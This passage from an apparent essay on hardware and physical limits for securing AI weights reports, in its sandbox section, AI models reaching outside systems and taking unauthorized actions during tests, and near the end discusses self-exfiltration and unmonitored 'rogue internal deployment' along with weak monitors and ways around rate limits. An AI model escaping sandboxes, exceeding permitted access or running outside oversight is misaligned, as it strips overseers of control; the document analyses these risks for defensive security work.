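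If the 1,000-bit-per-second channel slowed in the same proportion, sending 1 kilobyte would take three days instead of 8 seconds, and sending a 256-bit key would take a little over two hours. Stealing 1 TB would take about 8 million years. A real receiver would probably do worse with such a faint signal. Even so, shielding alone may not protect a key from an attacker who can transmit undisturbed for a day.

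The draft cites a US National Security Agency specification for shielded racks but leaves open whether a reduced version would be enough. It also does not settle whether a Weight Enclave, the part of the network that holds the weights, needs its own rack, room or building, or how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression, which all have to pass through the walls.

A larger uncertainty is how far the air gap extends. The isolated network can include several data centres and even an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The data still travels through cables outside the protected buildings, where its isolation depends on the encryption devices rather than on physical disconnection. The draft raises the question of whether any such link can be secure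 against a nation state.

The draft also calls Weight Enclaves "air-gapped", but they don't meet NIST's definition because each receives code and sends out the model's answers over a connection to the rest of the isolated network. The outbound cap protects the weights at the enclave's boundary, inside the air gap that surrounds the whole network. A spy who gets a drive inside the air gap but not inside the enclave still has to wait for the data to come through the cap.

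These defences mainly address human spies. The draft classes an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Many of the same measures would slow such a model, but this version includes none specifically for it. The draft comes from a non-profit task force and is still at version 0.1. NIST (2026) included a talk on it in the agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security.

### Isolation by software

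Many systems that people call isolated have a network connection that software is supposed to block. AI companies, for example, often test models in a sandbox, an environment that software seals off from other systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had reached outside systems during supposedly isolated tests.

Anthropic reported on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a configuration mistake had left an outside evaluator's environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the evaluator could measure their abilities.

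Claude had also been told during the test that it had no internet access. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems they found were real, and that they were too willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The mistaken statement about internet access may have contributed to this behavior. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the test is misconfigured.

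As Anthropic describes the disclosure, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. Checking the settings would not have prevented this. A far more capable attacker's time to find such a flaw should count as zero, so even a correctly configured sandbox sets no physical floor on breach time.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this incident, unlike others that summer, was not a failure of isolation.

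Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations that ran in its own sandbox, it found that models had used various configuration mistakes, but it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems.

The company has since added a monitor that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run, and has moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. It asks evaluators to check the configuration before every test and to have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

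These measures make an escape less likely, but they are not an air gap. A wrong setting or an undiscovered flaw can open a software barrier instantly, while a missing cable has to be installed by someone. Even Anthropic's recommended sandbox keeps one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. A test with a true air gap would need both the weights and the computers that run the model on the isolated side.

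## Rate limits built into hardware

A system that has to answer outsiders cannot have an air gap, but hardware can still limit how fast it answers. A limit counts as a hardware limit if nobody on the side it restrains can reprogram the component that enforces it. The table lists four designs from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What someone needs to raise the limit | Physical presence needed? |
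|---|---|---|
| Software setting | An administrator's password, or a flaw that gives the same control | No |
| Firmware that accepts signed updates | A new version with a valid signature, or a flaw in the signature check | Often not |
| Fixed-function circuit | A way to alter, replace or disrupt the circuit | Yes, at the device or earlier in its supply chain |
| Link physically unable to go faster | A faster link, or an additional one | Yes |

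The same device can belong in different rows for different attackers. Suppose a limiter at a data centre's exit can be configured only from a separate management network. An intruder on the servers inside cannot change the limit, but an intruder on the management network can change it like any other setting.

### Limits that accept updates

Firmware is the software stored in a device to run its basic functions. Manufacturers want to be able to correct it after a sale, so many devices accept a new version if it is digitally signed with the manufacturer's secret key. A rate limit enforced by such firmware is only as reliable as the manufacturer's control over what it signs.

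In February 2021 the chip company Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that halved its speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. A month later Nvidia accidentally released a driver without part of the limiter, so users could get around that part without stealing a key or tampering with a card. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, and Nvidia could not recall the copies already in circulation, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*.

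Signing keys also expose the people who hold them to coercion, much as vault combinations exposed bank cashiers. Google tried to remove this risk from its Pixel 2 phone, whose security chip limits how fast anyone can guess the password. *Insider attack resistance* (Willden, 2018) describes how the chip installs new password-checking firmware only after someone enters the user's correct password. Google can force an update without the password, but this wipes the secrets needed to decrypt the user's data. A thief with both the phone and Google's signing key could therefore remove the limit, but would lose the data.

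### Guessing a passcode

Apple's phones combine a fixed time per guess with delays that grow after each mistake. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* gives the fixed time as about 80 milliseconds. It comes from a deliberately long calculation that uses a secret number built into the phone's chip, so an attacker has to run every guess on the phone itself and cannot hand the work to a thousand faster computers. The time to try every code is

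T = number of possible codes × time per guess

At 0.08 seconds per attempt, trying all 1,000,000 six-digit codes would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Trying every four-digit code would take 13 minutes, and trying every six-character code made of lowercase letters and digits would take five and a half years.

The phone imposes growing delays, starting with 1 minute after the fourth wrong guess, then 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours and 8 hours. After the tenth wrong guess, it locks and has to be connected to a computer. Ten guesses therefore take at least 12 hours and 21 minutes, and the chance that one of them matches a random six-digit code is 1 in 100,000. If the phone kept imposing the eight-hour delay instead of locking, trying every code would take about 900 years. If the code is the owner's birthday, an attacker who knows that date may need only one guess.

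The growing delays can fail while the fixed time per guess still holds. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone 5c that had belonged to a terrorist suspect. The order, which the Department of Justice published, required Apple to supply software that would disable automatic erasure and add no delay between guesses "beyond what is incurred by Apple hardware". Apple could write and sign such software, so it was able to remove the growing delays. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes at the remaining 80 milliseconds each would have taken about 13 minutes. Apple opposed the order, and the court cancelled it in March after the government got into the phone without the company's help, according to a case summary by Choi (2017).

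Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, showed that an attacker could keep guessing the phone's passcode by restoring its memory so that the count of wrong guesses returned to an earlier value. Earlier that year, the FBI's director had told reporters that this widely suggested method did not work. It required possession of the phone, considerable skill and less than $100 of parts, and it risked destroying the phone. Skorobogatov estimated that it could try all four-digit codes in about 20 hours and all six-digit codes in about three months.

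Apple has since moved the count of guesses to a separate chip that can detect tampering and whose code nobody can change. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, devices released since autumn 2020 add one to the count before checking a guess, and erase the protected data if the count exceeds the limit. Someone with physical access can also make a chip skip a security check by disturbing its power supply or clock. Apple adds circuits that monitor both and halt the security processor if either leaves its safe range.

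In 2022 the company Passware began selling police and other investigators a tool that bypasses the limit on the number of password guesses on some Macs with Apple's T2 security chip. The tool cannot avoid the fixed time each guess takes, and manages only 10 to 20 a second, because each guess has to run on the Mac's own chip, according to Passware's datasheet. Older Macs without this protection allowed tens of thousands a second, according to TechSpot's *Password-recovery firm claims it can crack passwords on Macs*. At 15 guesses a second, a list of 500,000 common passwords takes about nine hours instead of less than a minute, and a random password of six lowercase letters and digits would take up to 4.6 years.

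A limit on each device also does little to prevent a breach somewhere in a large group of devices. An attacker who made ten guesses on each of 100,000 phones with random six-digit codes would have a 63% chance of opening at least one. Few attackers could get hold of that many phones, but the same calculation applies to an online service that allows ten guesses per account, which an attacker can reach from anywhere.

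### One-way links

A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so the link's capacity in the reverse direction is zero, whatever software runs there.

The protection a diode gives depends on which way it points. A diode pointing into a protected network lets updates enter and prevents stolen files from leaving through it, but it does not stop sabotage like Stuxnet. A diode pointing outwards lets a power station send readings to its head office without exposing its controls to commands from there. It gives little protection against theft, since a 1 gigabit per second diode would let 1 TB out in 2.2 hours.

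A public AI service has to receive prompts and send answers, so a single diode is not enough. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions would work, but together they make an ordinary two-way connection. The operator could still strongly enforce an outbound cap by choosing a very slow diode for the outward direction.

Diodes are awkward to use because the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. It has to send extra copies or error-correcting data, and on-site technicians with no hostile intent may be tempted to connect a return cable during a repair. Some products sold as diodes also enforce the direction with software or firmware, so they belong in one of the weaker rows of the table. Even a correctly designed product might arrive with a working return path, since ordinary optical modules contain both a light source and a detector.

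The light source may also act as an unintended receiver, because light-emitting diodes respond weakly to light. The laser channel in the previous section used this effect to get data into a device. A careful designer would check that nothing connected to the light source could read such a signal.

### Slowing the links between AI chips

Limits on bandwidth could also restrict what AI chips do. If countries agreed not to train larger models, for example, an inspector would want to confirm that a data centre was only running existing models. Servers exchange much more data when many of them train a model together than when they answer customers, because training requires them to constantly share updates to the model's weights. A cap on the bandwidth between servers should therefore slow training far more than ordinary service.

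Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the data rates needed to train a model with 671 billion parameters and to run it for customers. In training, each server group would have to send about 1.3 TB of corrections per step and receive the same amount. At ten seconds a step, that is roughly 260 GB per second in total. A rack of 72 chips running the model for customers would need only about 1.4 MB per second.

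Supervised by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, they also built a small prototype with two servers and two chips in each. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, compared with about 10 KB per second for answering text prompts. Generating images reached about 700 KB per second, under the proposed limit of 1 MB per second.

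The prototype also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and combine their results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. DiLoCo cut the data exchanged from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected it, because the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second.

Detecting the bursts is easier than slowing the training. Sending 10 TB takes about 83 minutes at 2 GB per second. It would take 116 days under a hard cap of 1 MB per second, but DiLoCo's 100 GB would take only 28 hours. The cap would therefore slow ordinary training about 2,000-fold and DiLoCo roughly 20-fold. Both figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest models might behave differently.

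Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable", because it is software running on the computers of the company under inspection. It also did not monitor every network port. A rate limit would also delay servers, which have to load a model before they can run it. At 1 MB per second, loading a 140 GB model would take 39 hours, so the operator would need an exception for loading, which an attacker could try to misuse.

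In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, a company that develops technology for such inspections, proposes a stricter design. It would divide a data centre into "pods", each just large enough to run the largest permitted model, and cap each pod's outside link at 1 gigabit per second in each direction. Pods could not contact one another directly, and a router would send each incoming request to a random pod.

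The company estimates that training a model ten times larger than the current largest would take at least 350 times as long. Most of the estimate follows from a short calculation:

1. Without the cap, one pod could train on about 12,000 tokens per second.
2. The larger model would not fit in one pod, so the operator would have to split it across 16. Each token would then require 30 transfers between pods, or about 246 KB in total after compression.
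3. The cap of 125 MB per second allows only about 510 tokens per second, which is a 24-fold slowdown.
4. Only one pod in 16 holds the part of the model that a given transfer needs, so random routing multiplies the slowdown by 16, to about 380.

The cap provides more than half of the protection, in multiplicative terms, and the router provides the rest. If the operator could choose which pods sat behind each router, it could group pods holding the same part of the model, and the slowdown would fall from 370 to about 25. Lucid Computing's reference training run would normally take 440 pods three months. A secret fleet of 10,000 pods would need about four years at a slowdown of 370 and a little over three months at 25. The proposed remedy is for an auditor to reassign pods to routers at random, perhaps every week. After each reassignment, moving the parts of the model to suit the new arrangement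 would take 30 to 70 hours through the capped links.

The slowdown also depends on the margin left for busy periods. The cap is at least twice the heaviest legitimate traffic in the company's model, and that traffic includes many images. Text alone would need no more than about 6 MB per second, so a data centre that handled only text could have a cap ten times lower and a slowdown ten times greater. A cap of 10 gigabits per second would reduce the estimated slowdown from 350-fold to 35-fold.

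These figures are tentative. The company used Claude to generate the appendix that contains them, and had not yet built the design or had anyone try to defeat it. The figures also cover only models too large for one pod. An existing model could be trained further inside a pod with little use of the capped link.

The main weakness of interconnect limits is that better training methods can reduce the required quantity Q, and anyone can invent such a method without physical access to the chips. Engineers have already adapted in this way to a milder limit. To comply with regulations, Nvidia cut the H800 chip's fast link to neighbouring chips from 900 to 400 GB per second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. Its engineers avoided the training technique that depended most on this link and gave each server eight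 fast network cards. They also had the chips calculate while data was in transit, so that much of the communication added no delay, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### Timing a reply

Some ways of enforcing export controls or treaties depend on knowing where AI chips are. A chip's owner could make it report a false location, but the speed of light allows a check that does not rely on the owner's honesty. Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed the basic method, called distance bounding, in 1993.

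A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other device should have. If the signed reply arrives after a time t, the distance d to whatever holds the key is at most

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the return journey. The number has to be unpredictable, or the chip could send its reply early.

If a server in London receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the key is within 1,500 km. It could be in Madrid or Warsaw, but not in Moscow, about 2,500 km away, because light would need nearly 17 milliseconds for the round trip. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which would reduce the maximum distance to 1,000 km, but the inspector should not assume that the reply used fibre all the way, because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

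A regulator can accept a fast reply as evidence that a chip is in a permitted area, because an owner can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. A slow reply is not evidence of smuggling, since distance, a busy network, or a deliberate delay by the owner could each cause it.

Allowing for processing delay weakens the check. If the inspector subtracts 5 milliseconds for the time the chip needs to sign, and it really needs only 1, the chip could be 600 km farther away than the inspector calculates. It is safer to subtract nothing and place trusted servers closer to the chips.

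The check also locates only the key, and the chip may be somewhere else. An owner has the physical access needed to try to extract the key, and one who managed it could leave the key in a small device near the server and ship the chip elsewhere. A factory that secretly kept copies of the keys could help owners do the same without opening any chips. One precaution is to have each chip generate its own key during manufacture, as Apple does for its phones, so that the manufacturer never has a copy.

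A chip may be exactly where it should be and still be used over the internet by someone in another country, and even perfectly precise timing would not reveal this.

### Testing a limit from outside

The most direct test is to try to exceed the limit. Testers should start on the restrained side with every password an intruder might obtain and with the manufacturer's drawings, as the European safe testers do. They can send data as fast as possible while a separate instrument at the far end measures what arrives. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires regular tests of whether data can get out, though each organization decides how often.

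A test like this can show that a limit fails, but passing it is weaker evidence that the limit holds, since a far more capable attacker may try something the testers did not. Inspecting the hardware provides further evidence. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests of critical parts, and for organizations to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. If someone had altered 1% of a large shipment, a random sample of a few hundred chips would very probably include an altered one. Sampling is much less useful for a limiter at a single exit, because altering that one device is enough to defeat the limit.

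Chips can also send signed reports of the software they are running, a process called attestation. Cloud companies already use it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between existing systems and ones that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. This is a serious limitation when the state being inspected owns the data centre.

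The outsider could instead supply the limiter, but the operator may then worry that the device is spying on its traffic. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could install its own device, in series on the same cable. Data could then pass no faster than the slower device allowed, and anyone trying to raise the limit would have to defeat both. Each device would only have to count and delay encrypted data, not read it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also focuses on the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world, and aims to check traffic there without a processor that both sides have to trust.

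None of this helps if data can go around the limiter. The inspector therefore has to trace every cable and look inside the servers for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Someone could add a part after the inspector leaves, so Lucid Computing's design also relies on cameras, secure enclosures and random visits. The inspector should repeat the speed test after any repair that involves opening an enclosure.

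## How long physical actions take

Some attacks require physical steps, such as carrying a drive out of a building or having a supplier make and deliver equipment. Greater intelligence does not make a delivery lorry go faster, so these steps seem like good candidates for a physical floor on breach time.

An action's *customary duration*, which includes queues, paperwork and caution, can be much longer than its *physical minimum*, the time it would take if everything were ready and nobody had to wait. Engineers normally judge concrete by its strength 28 days after pouring, a period that is partly chemistry and partly convention. Concrete typically has about two-thirds of that strength after a week, and road crews in a hurry can change the chemistry by using rapid-setting mixes that carry traffic within hours.

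Only the physical minimum can serve as a floor against a far more capable attacker, because money, planning or persuasion may remove the rest.

### Three months to make a chip

Chip manufacturing is a useful example because the industry measures its delays closely. A factory builds chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, one patterned layer at a time. An advanced chip can take 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. The article gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer and a forecast, made before 7-nanometre chips entered production, that they would take 80 to 85 days. ECIA, an electronic components trade association, gives an average manufacturing time of 12 weeks, rising to more than six months for complex chips.

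Factories compare the total time with the time in the machines using a ratio called the X-factor:

X = total time / process time

A factory's X-factor is the total time a lot (a batch of wafers) spends in production divided by the time it spends being processed. At an X-factor of 3, a lot spends two hours waiting or in transit for every hour of processing, according to FabTime (2007), a company that sells software to chip factories. An industry reader commenting on the Semiconductor Engineering article wrote that good factories often aim for an X-factor between 2 and 3. If a chip takes 84 days to make at an X-factor of 3, its wafers spend 28 days in the machines and 56 days waiting or moving between them. At an X-factor of 2, they would spend 42 days in the machines and 42 days waiting or moving.

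Factories accept these queues because idle machines are expensive. In the simplest textbook model, with one machine, random arrivals and random processing times,

X = 1 / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of the time that the machine is busy. X is 2 for a machine that is busy half the time, 5 at 80% and 20 at 95%. Real factories do much better, because similar machines can share a queue and work arrives more regularly, but their queues also grow steeply as they fill up. The US Semiconductor Industry Association counts anything above 80% as full use. In SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), it reported that factories had been running above 95% since December 2020.

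A customer can skip most of the waiting even in a busy factory. Staff carry the most urgent lots by hand, often with one employee per shift responsible for each, and may hold machines idle so that the lot never queues (FabTime, 2024). Such a lot still takes about 1.2 times its process time. The 84-day chip would therefore take 34 days if it normally takes three times its process time, or 50 days if it normally takes twice its process time.

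Few customers can do this at once. Each hand-carried lot is likely to take longer if there are more than one or two in the factory. A less urgent kind of priority lot goes to the front of each queue and adds its processing time to the wait of every lot behind it. At TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, priority runs carry large premiums and customers cannot count on getting one, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. Wccftech's *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay* cites the bank JPMorgan for a claim that some customers will pay double.

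Even the process time includes some waiting, because a finished wafer stays at the machine until the rest of its lot is done. Robert Leachman, who studies factories at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Semiconductor Engineering the example of a machine that spends one minute on each wafer. The robot may not be able to take the lot away for 45 minutes.

The Japanese company Rapidus has built a factory that processes wafers one at a time at every step, whereas conventional factories process them in batches at some steps. Its chief executive presented the following comparison for 2-nanometre chips, which are more advanced than 7-nanometre chips (Koike, 2025, in *Up and Running with Rapidus*).

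| Type of factory | Ordinary run | Priority run |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with some batch steps | 120 days | 50 days |
| Single wafers throughout | 50 days | 15 days |

These are in-house research figures, not production results. The top row fits the earlier estimate fairly well. If the 50-day priority run takes 1.2 times the process time, the process time is about 42 days, and roughly two-thirds of the ordinary run is spent waiting.

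Rapidus also reported one measured time. Its first test lot, started on June 16, 2025, took 12 days and 18 hours, and by July 10 the company had measured the electrical behaviour of its transistors. The new factory presumably had little other work, and a test lot may need fewer layers than a finished chip. According to van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, Rapidus plans to start mass production in 2027, so it has yet to show that it can maintain this speed in a full factory. Some machines also handle fewer wafers when they work on one at a time, which raises costs and could lengthen production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

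A new chip involves delays before and after the wafer stage. The factory needs masks, which are the templates for each layer's pattern. Mask makers expected each mask for a 7-nanometre chip to take about nine and a half days on average. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA. The longest delay may come before any of this. Culpium reports that TSMC's customers have to commit about six months before production starts. Fabrication and packaging then take another four to six months, so a customer may have to commit up to a year before delivery.

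A well-funded customer with priority at every stage might find only about two months of that year hard to remove, or less if Rapidus's figures hold up. A customer who needed a new factory would wait much longer. SIA puts the average construction time at 18 to 24 months, and Rapidus took a little over 21 months from breaking ground to starting its first test lot.

### Moving a drive across an ocean

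London and New York are about 5,570 km apart. A cargo ship travelling at 20 knots takes about six days to make the crossing, not counting time in port. An express courier typically takes one to three days, most of it spent on collection, sorting, customs and delivery. A passenger carrying the drive can fly the route in about eight hours.

The physical minimum is lower still. In 1996 a Concorde flew from New York to London in just under three hours, and an object moving as fast as a satellite in low orbit would cover the distance in about 12 minutes. Passengers can't currently book a flight at either speed, so eight hours is a reasonable practical minimum for a thief who has to move the drive itself. Unlike the chip customer, this thief can avoid nearly all the waiting by buying an ordinary plane ticket.

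Once the drive is outside the protected building, the thief can send its contents over any fast internet connection instead of flying with it. Sending 1 TB at 1 gigabit per second takes 2.2 hours, whether the buyer is nearby or on another continent. Overseas travel adds a delay only if the thief has to deliver the drive itself or has no fast connection.

### Whether the outside world limits very capable AI

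In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the speed of the outside world would limit even AI far more capable than people. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, which limits how quickly experiments on them can be done, and scientists often need one result before they can design the next experiment. Building hardware and communicating with people also take time.

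Some problems also need data that nobody has, and Amodei argues that intelligence can't make up for the lack. His example is particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

Amodei still expects rapid progress, because he thinks AI will gradually find ways around many of these limits. He suggests that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That is only about ten times the normal pace, even though he imagines millions of AI systems, each working at least ten times as fast as a person.

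Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They treat this bottleneck as a starting point and ask whether drug testing could be faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention.

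Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's essay as an example of the view that AI will easily overcome such obstacles. This seems a little unfair, since the essay discusses the obstacles at some length, though Amodei clearly expects AI to overcome them sooner than Kapoor and colleagues do.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think these delays offer less protection. They argue that an AI without a body could get physical work done by paying, persuading or deceiving people, and could use existing equipment. They also expect a superhuman AI to learn more from each experiment than people do, and so to need fewer.

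Suppose a company spends nine months designing a chip and three months making it. An AI that could design the chip instantly would cut the project from a year to three months, and greater intelligence would not shorten it further while production still took three months. Amodei's argument is about limits of this kind. But if the AI also obtained a priority run, production might take 34 days, and the whole project would be about eleven times as fast as the original. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable planner to keep finding changes like this.

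Much of the disagreement arises because these writers are considering different durations. Kapoor and colleagues mainly consider how long hospitals, companies and regulators take to adopt something new. These are customary durations, and an attacker who does not ask for permission can skip many of them. The durations of Amodei's cell experiments are closer to physical minimums, but the experiments serve goals such as curing a particular disease, which limit the choice of what to study. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the fastest plan that would serve an attacker's purpose, which might not involve any experiments.

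The main factual question left is how many trials a very capable planner would need. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made the extreme claim that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. Even if that is true, it would not yet know that the theory was right, because three frames of an apple fit Newton's theory just as well. Physicists needed much finer measurements, such as those of Mercury's orbit, to tell the two apart.

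Protein research offers better evidence, some of it supporting each side. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict many shapes in minutes, and by 2022 the company had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent five decades collecting.

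Automation can also extract more information from each trial. Milad Abolhasani's laboratory at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that a robotic chemistry system had collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods in the same time. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one varied the conditions continuously and took a measurement every half second, which produced more data without making the reactions any faster.

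Chipmakers hope for a similar gain. Advanced designs now take about a year to reach a commercially acceptable share of working chips, compared with three to six months for older ones, according to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. Rapidus aims to cut this to three to six months by adjusting its process after each wafer instead of after each batch. Tests to confirm this were still under way when Futurum wrote.

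In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone could be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's limits, because AI might put far more thought into a single topic than all of civilization has so far. This argument applies more strongly to a defender who relies on a slow step than to Amodei's general forecast, since an attacker needs only one way around that step. It does not show that a faster way exists in any particular case.

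### How a plan can finish sooner at the same physical speed

**Preparation.** In June 2021 the Chinese company Broad Group put up a ten-storey apartment building in Changsha in 28 hours and 45 minutes. It had already made the building's modules in a factory, so the crew on site only had to stack and connect them. Someone watching the site would have seen just over a day of construction, although the whole job took much longer.

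An attacker can prepare in the same way. The time a defender gains is

remaining delay = total duration − time already spent when the defender notices

If a plan takes a year and its first suspicious step comes in the last week, the defender has at most a week. Many slow steps, such as ordering chips, renting a warehouse or hiring staff, are routine for ordinary companies. A defender who counts the full year as time to respond assumes that somebody will recognize the chip order as part of an attack.

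**Parallel work.** If a plan requires a day's work at each of 50 sites, one person would take 50 days, but 50 people could finish in a day. The attacker can hire them, and they don't need to know what the visits are for. Adding people can shorten a plan only to the time taken by its longest chain of dependent steps, which must be done in order like the squarings in Rivest's puzzle.

Parallel work can shorten some of these chains too. Suppose an engineer is looking for the best of 1,000 furnace settings, and each two-week test shows whether the setting was too high or too low. With k tests at a time, the engineer can divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts in every round, so the number of rounds is about

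log 1,000 / log (k + 1)

| Tests at a time | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 6 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 weeks |

The engineer saves time by running more tests than necessary. Adding more furnaces can't bring the time below two weeks, but someone who could predict the right setting from theory might need only one furnace and one test to confirm it. Running 999 furnaces would also be expensive and hard to hide.

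**Choosing a plan with no slow step.** An attacker who needs a lot of computing power can get it in several ways. The times for the last two plans in the table are rough estimates based on normal commercial practice.

| Plan | Main source of delay | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Build a chip factory | Construction | 18 to 24 months before production |
| Order a new chip from an existing factory | Booking and production | Up to a year |
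| Obtain a priority run | Production | 5 to 7 weeks, plus masks and packaging |
| Buy finished chips | Finding a seller and delivery | Days to weeks |
| Rent chips in a data centre | Opening an account | Minutes to days |

The time it takes to make a chip has no effect on the last two plans, because they use chips that have already been made. Chip production can therefore limit how fast the whole world's computing grows while barely delaying one attacker, who may need only a small share of the existing chips.

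In the faster plans, sellers may check who the buyer is, and the owner of a data centre can monitor its customers and cut them off. These measures may well stop an attacker, but they depend on people and software rather than on a physical limit.

An attacker has less choice when the target is a particular object. If the only copy of a model is on drives in a locked vault, someone or something has to reach the vault, open it and bring the data out. The distance to the vault sets a minimum travel time, which is close to zero for an employee already standing at the door.

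## Routes to harm that avoid the floor

Breach time is the time along the fastest open route, so a faster route could make a floor of several months irrelevant even if the floor works as designed. An outbound cap delays an attacker who has to send a lot of data through the capped connection, but it does little against an intruder who can do the damage from inside the building or who only wants a password. An attacker may also get an employee to help, or find a copy of the weights somewhere with weaker protection.

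### Using the model where it is

An intruder who controls the servers that run a model can use it there, sending in only prompts and taking out only answers. At two bytes per token, a 1,000-token answer is 2 kilobytes. A link of 1 megabit per second would take months to carry 1 TB of stolen data, but it can carry about 60 such answers every second. If the aim is to sabotage the company's own research, the answers don't have to leave the building, and an air gap adds no delay once the attack is inside.

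Greenblatt acknowledged this gap in the upload limits he proposed in 2024. He thought unmonitored use inside the data centre could still cause huge problems but was probably considerably less bad than theft. He also guessed that a company could make such use hard to carry out without the company eventually noticing. Theft is a reasonable thing to rank as worse for most human attackers, because a company can end misuse on its own servers by turning them off but cannot recall a stolen copy. A thief can also run that copy on as many chips as they can pay for, while an intruder is limited to the chips they can use unnoticed.

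A model might also do this on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, runs unmonitored on Anthropic's systems for a sustained period. The report treats this separately from self-exfiltration, in which the model copies weights to an outside server. Anthropic rated its monitoring of the model's activity as a moderate safeguard against self-exfiltration but a weak one against a rogue internal deployment. Many employees might investigate unexplained chip use because chips are valuable, but Anthropic rated this safeguard as weak too. The only safeguard against a rogue internal deployment that it rated as moderate was its evidence that the model was unlikely to attempt one.

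Running a model can take far fewer chips than secretly distilling one. Sixteen chips with 192 GB of memory each could hold a 1.5 TB copy and leave about half their memory free. That is 0.016% of the chips at a company with 100,000 of them.

Anthropic also judged that the escape of a copy of Opus 4.6 had less potential for catastrophe than most of the other scenarios it considered, even if the copy found computing power and kept running. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt's ranking, but he was comparing what attackers could do after hacking a data centre, and they may bring their own chips, staff and plans, which an escaped model would have to find. A model that stays inside an AI company might be able to tamper with safety research or with the training of later models, so for a model acting alone, staying could well be more dangerous than escaping.

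In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

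People with access to a model can misuse it where it runs, without breaking in. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These figures measure access, not misuse, but a cap on outbound data would not have hindered anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

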